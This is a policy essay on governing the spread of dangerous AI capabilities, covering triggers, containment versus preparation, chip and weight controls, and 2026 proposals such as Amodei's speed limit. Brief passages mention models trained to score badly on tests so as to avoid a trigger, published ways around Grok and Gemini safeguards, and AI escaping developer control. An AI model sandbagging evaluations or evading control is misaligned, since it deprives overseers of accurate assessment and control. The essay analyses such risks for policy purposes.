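In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but that is also when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

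A rule requiring 3D printers to block gun parts, for example, would have been much easier to introduce in 2012, when at least 99% of today's machines did not yet exist. But nobody had yet shown that a printed gun could work, so lawmakers would have been regulating a hobby based on a guess.

Collingridge recommended measures that people can easily correct if they turn out to be mistaken, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. By this standard, a weak signal justifies a short delay, extra monitoring or a test, while a permanent ban needs stronger evidence. OpenAI could lift its restriction on GPT-2 at any time, but it could not have withdrawn the model after publication. This is a reason to wait when the signals are unclear, provided the delay has a fixed end and someone uses it to learn more.

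The dilemma doesn't excuse every late response. The harm face-swapping did to women was plain from the first weeks, when the forum was still small.

### A trigger agreed in advance

People can avoid arguing about a signal when it appears by deciding beforehand how they will respond to it. Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds for AI systems that automate AI research, but call them "communication tools, not triggers for action", since the thresholds bind nobody. A trigger for action needs a measurement, a threshold, an action and someone who has promised to carry it out.

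Suppose that in April 2026 a group of software companies had agreed to postpone new features, ship security fixes within days and keep extra staff on call for 60 days once any open-weight model scored at least half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, so the threshold would be 28.6. The table shows what would have happened under this threshold and two alternatives.

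| Score needed | Model that reaches it | Earliest start | Days before GLM-5.3's weights | 60 days end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 73 | 15 August |
| 28.6 | Kimi K3 | 23 July | 36 | 21 September |
| 50 | GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 14 | 13 October |

With the lowest threshold, the companies could have returned to normal 13 days before the dangerous model arrived. With the highest, they would have had only two weeks to prepare, and only if they trusted Z.ai's own score. Waiting for an independent assessment of GLM-5.3 would have delayed their start until September, after the weights were public. The middle threshold works best here, but it is easy to choose a good threshold in hindsight.

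To weigh the costs of error, suppose that the 60 days of extra work cost $20 million and prevent $200 million in losses if an open-weight match arrives during that time. These are invented figures. If the companies act and no match arrives, they waste $20 million. If they don't act and one does arrive, they are $180 million worse off than if they had acted. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a match, p, satisfies:

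p × 200 > 20, or p > 10%

Based on AISI's lag, the match would come between 7 August and 7 November, a span of 92 days. The companies' 60 days end on 21 September, 45 days into that span. If every date were equally likely, the probability of a match before then, p, would be 45/92, or about 49%. Even half that, 24%, would be high enough that the companies should act. But if the extra work prevented only $30 million in losses, acting would be justified only if p exceeded 67%, so they should wait.

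The agreement also has to specify who runs the test and how. The British and American testers gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 on ExploitBench, while another published figure was 21.4, so the parties would have disputed whether the model had reached a threshold of 23. The result can also depend on the time allowed. Z.ai reported that, in a different test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, according to Baptista and Chen. If the threshold were 55% of the leader's total, GLM-5.3 would reach it in the two-hour test but not in the six-hour one.

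A company could also try to avoid setting off the trigger by holding back its scores or training its model to do badly on the chosen test. Private tests would make this harder, and the agreement could treat a refusal to allow testing as a reason to act. Reviewing the action before it expires would also help keep a deadline chosen in April from ending the extra work just before a stronger model comes out.

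## Should the time be used to contain or to prepare?

People who agree on a trigger still have to decide what to do when a model reaches it. They can try to stop the capability from spreading or prepare for it to spread. Most governments and companies do some of each, but they disagree about how long containment can last and how much it hinders defenders.

### The case for lasting denial

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for permanently keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small pariah states. They reason that the threat of retaliation can restrain a large state, but terrorists are less predictable, so the only safe course is to limit what they can do.

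They think a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they call restriction debatable. They would restrict it if it favours attackers and the harm could be catastrophic, and they include biological weapons and attacks on power and water systems here. Biological weapons favour attackers because a pathogen multiplies by itself and a cure takes a long time to develop. Much of the software in power and water systems goes unpatched for years because the machines can't stop for an update or the software's maker no longer exists. They accept that frequently updated software such as Chrome is easier to defend.

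They propose three kinds of control:

- **Chips.** Sellers of advanced AI chips would need a licence that records each buyer and resale, and inspectors would check that the chips are where they should be. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country.
- **Weights.** Developers would protect weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. Governments would agree to ban the publication of any model as good as an expert virologist.
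- **Safeguards.** Models would refuse dangerous requests, and companies would check who a customer is before unlocking risky biology. A developer would be presumed partly liable if its model helped someone cause a disaster.

The plan does not require rival governments to trust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation, and China has as much to fear from a terrorist with a pathogen as the United States does.

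### Toner's case for a short delay

Toner accepts that the danger is real but thinks trying to deny access permanently would fail. Regulators can track the best models by watching a few very large computing clusters. But a terrorist needs only a model capable enough for an attack, and the cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability keeps falling. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that this cost falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $100,000 five years later, and regulators would have to watch far more people.

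Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer to build defences. Delaying wide release would lengthen the buffer, and she values the existing lag between private models and open ones. Forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier would also lengthen it, by letting work begin sooner. That work might include helping power and water companies improve their security, planning for recovery after a large attack, developing broad-spectrum vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner says she is not an expert in these fields and offers the list only as a sketch.

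Part of the dispute is over what "nonproliferation" means. Toner finds that many people who call for it want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, do seem to want to deny access indefinitely.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release object that even a short restriction can hurt defenders more than attackers. They can point to June 2026, when the US government told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Khawam (2026), *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the company couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. Four days later, anyone could download GLM-5.2, a weaker model. Criminals therefore had a new tool in the same week that Anthropic's paying customers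 lost access to the two models. This is a good argument against the licence requirement, but a weaker one against restrictions that let known defenders keep their access.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* how much risk an open model adds to what people can already do, which they call its marginal risk. They say an analyst should first name the threat and the attacker, then describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst can then look for evidence of added risk, judge how easily defenders could respond, and state the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues judged only one of seven earlier misuse studies complete by this standard.

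They also describe benefits of open models that a closed service can't easily match. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has retired the model.

They applied their method to two threats and found that open models added little risk in finding software flaws but considerable risk in making sexual deepfakes. They reached the first result in February 2024, on the assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. By the end of August 2026, GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. Defenders with access to Mythos 5 still had a better tool, but most defenders didn't have access. The result on software flaws is therefore a poor guide to the models of 2026, even if the method is sound.

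The method also depends heavily on the baseline. If analysts compare each open model only with the one before it, every release may look acceptable even though the total change is large, as it was on ExploitBench in summer 2026. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, such as a restricted release. They also acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has foreseen.

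### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, which aims to prevent dangerous use, defence, which aims to stop such use from succeeding, and remedy, which aims to repair the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a threat that shows the difference. An attacker takes over internet-connected thermostats and switches them on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. If an AI model let a small group do this, measures of the kind that Bernardi and colleagues suggest for infrastructure would include the following.

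| Kind of measure | Examples for the thermostat attack |
|---|---|
| Avoid | Agreements that let police track and prosecute attackers across borders |
| Defend | Using AI to find and patch flaws in the thermostats; sharing warnings between companies |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; spare equipment; practised plans for restarting the grid |

None of these measures has to work perfectly. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence stops 60% of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed, the remaining damage is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10% of what it would have been. This calculation assumes the measures work independently, but they may not, because a group that can evade the police is probably also better at getting past a patch.

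Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a repeated cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. Carrying out the response can be very slow even when the risk is well understood, as it was with smoking, which governments took decades to act against. Bernardi and colleagues therefore also want developers to release their most advanced models in stages, which makes preparation partly dependent on containment.

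### Whether defences can arrive in time

RAND puts the average time between minor updates for industrial control systems at 178 days. The head start after Claude Mythos Preview was 143 days, so a power company could have spent all of it waiting for one update. Most of the flaws that Project Glasswing reported in open-source software also went unfixed. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI says that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

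Firefox users, by contrast, received hundreds of fixes within weeks, and large hosting companies had the PHP2Shell fix before the public did. A buffer of a few months therefore works well for software that updates itself but poorly for the power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues are right to worry about infrastructure, but if patching it takes years, denial would have to last for years too. Meanwhile, a hospital can install a backup generator without waiting for a patch.

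### Whether attackers have other routes

Denying people access to a capability delays them most when they can neither build it nor steal it. Likewise, in Commey's rate-based model, restriction is worth less against an adversary who will soon find a substitute, as a spy agency often will. The hacking group Buckeye, for example, was using a version of an NSA tool about a year before the tool leaked. A terrorist group with no AI researchers probably has to wait until somebody publishes a suitable model.

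Hendrycks and colleagues have therefore chosen the right adversary for their plan. But every capable developer in every country would have to keep its weights private, and two recent graduates were enough to make a copy of GPT-2 public. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that, within about four years of GPT-3, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. An agreement among 29 organisations is conceivable, but it would constantly have to add new members.

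### Harms that allow no adequate defence

Some attacks are so destructive that stopping most of them isn't enough. Stopping 95% of attempted frauds would be an excellent result for a bank, but the same rate would be disastrous for a pathogen that could start a pandemic. If ten groups each tried to release such a pathogen, and policing and screening had a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

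The case for denial is strongest in biology, where the two positions also overlap more than they appear to. Toner's list of preparations includes screening DNA orders, a control on materials that Hendrycks and colleagues also support. No biological material is as easy to control as nuclear material, but the ban on publishing expert-level virology models might at least keep lack of skill a barrier for longer.

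Sexual deepfakes are also hard to defend against, but they harm people one at a time, so Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme would presumably leave it open to debate whether to restrict them. Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to contain the general image models, many of which run on a phone or laptop. They would target models made to depict particular people and the distribution of the images.

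### What denial would have to watch

GLM-5.3's weights may fit on as few as four AI processors. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate in *AI and International Security* that the United States has more than five million such processors, so four would be less than a millionth of the US total.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that can determine their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. This would show that a chip had reached the wrong country, but not who was using it or why. The system could make it harder for a pariah state to build a large cluster, but it would miss a small group that rented four processors from a company in Ohio. To stop that group, the company would have to check its customers and the models they run. If the capability could later run on a home computer, the authorities would have to look there as well. Toner thinks chip controls are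 useless against someone with eight processors in a basement but more realistic for limiting who can build the largest clusters.

Controls inside chips would take time to reach most machines, as would New York's planned blocks in 3D printers. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the chip controls will be imperfect and expect them to improve as owners replace old hardware. But someone with a model's published weights can still run it on the old hardware.

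Safeguards don't last once a model's weights are published, either. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or risky biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. Closed models' safeguards have flaws too, though developers can fix them. FAR.AI found hundreds of general ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

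The ban on publishing certain model weights looks like the most useful of the proposed controls against terrorists. It is also the least invasive, because governments would have to watch dozens of developers instead of millions of chips. The ban would probably remain effective for years, but not permanently, since the number of capable developers grows as costs fall.

### What Toner's argument leaves out

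Toner acknowledges that preparation may fail. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and conflict between states, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." The defences may also be too hard to build in time.

She also warns that somebody may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer. Something milder happened with LLaMA, when volunteers made the leaked model smaller and much more useful within weeks.

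Toner's argument covers only people who misuse AI, not AI systems that escape their developers' control. She argues that societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of adapting to machines more capable than people. A window that starts when a developer demonstrates a model is also little help if the developer loses control of the model before anyone else has heard of it. Toner is more open to controls on the largest computing clusters when the danger is loss of control.

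### Proposals of 2026

US officials first focused on the release of closed models. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June the government asked OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6 and approve customers one at a time. The White House also introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reported that it did not cover open-weight ones. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered.

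If the framework leaves out open-weight models, it won't cover the models that nobody can withdraw after a mistake. US officials have an excuse for this, since most of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

Developers could also delay publishing a model's weights and offer it as a service first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 for two weeks. If every open-weight developer had agreed to wait six months between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and had kept to the agreement, GLM-5.3's weights would have come out on 14 February 2027. The head start after Mythos Preview would then have lasted 313 days instead of 143.

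The main objection is to that last condition. A developer that refuses to wait can end the delay for everyone and win users by doing so. OpenAI gained almost nothing by holding back the full GPT-2 once others had published a copy. A delay also affects defenders who need to run a model privately, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its break-in.

Others would rather American companies released more open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for American developers who publish weights. These policies might win ordinary users away from Chinese models, but they would probably not delay the spread of a dangerous capability, because an attacker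 can still choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

The most discussed plan comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on their risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace development as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

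Anthropic has already taken some steps alone. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), it postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and better protect their weights. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after training such a model, it will not use the model for research on improving future ones.

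Postponing training delays the first demonstration of a capability, but it doesn't lengthen the containment window, the time between that demonstration and the capability's spread. If rivals keep to their own schedules, the delay shortens the window by six weeks. Better protection of the weights lengthens the window by making theft less likely. The pause on general releases probably does too, since rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't query. But Amodei's speed limit is mainly meant to keep control of self-improving AI, the danger that Toner's argument excludes, so the length of the window isn't a fair test of the whole plan.

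Critics attack the plan from both sides. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping rules for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The company could gain from a law that slowed its competitors, but so far it has imposed the delays only on itself.

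In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short and wants development to stop. He imagines six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a group that says Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei replies that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

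An American law would not bind Z.ai, whose release ended the head start in August. Amodei's September essay therefore also called for coordination with China on AI safety. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could give defenders earlier warning, but it would not oblige anyone to delay a release.
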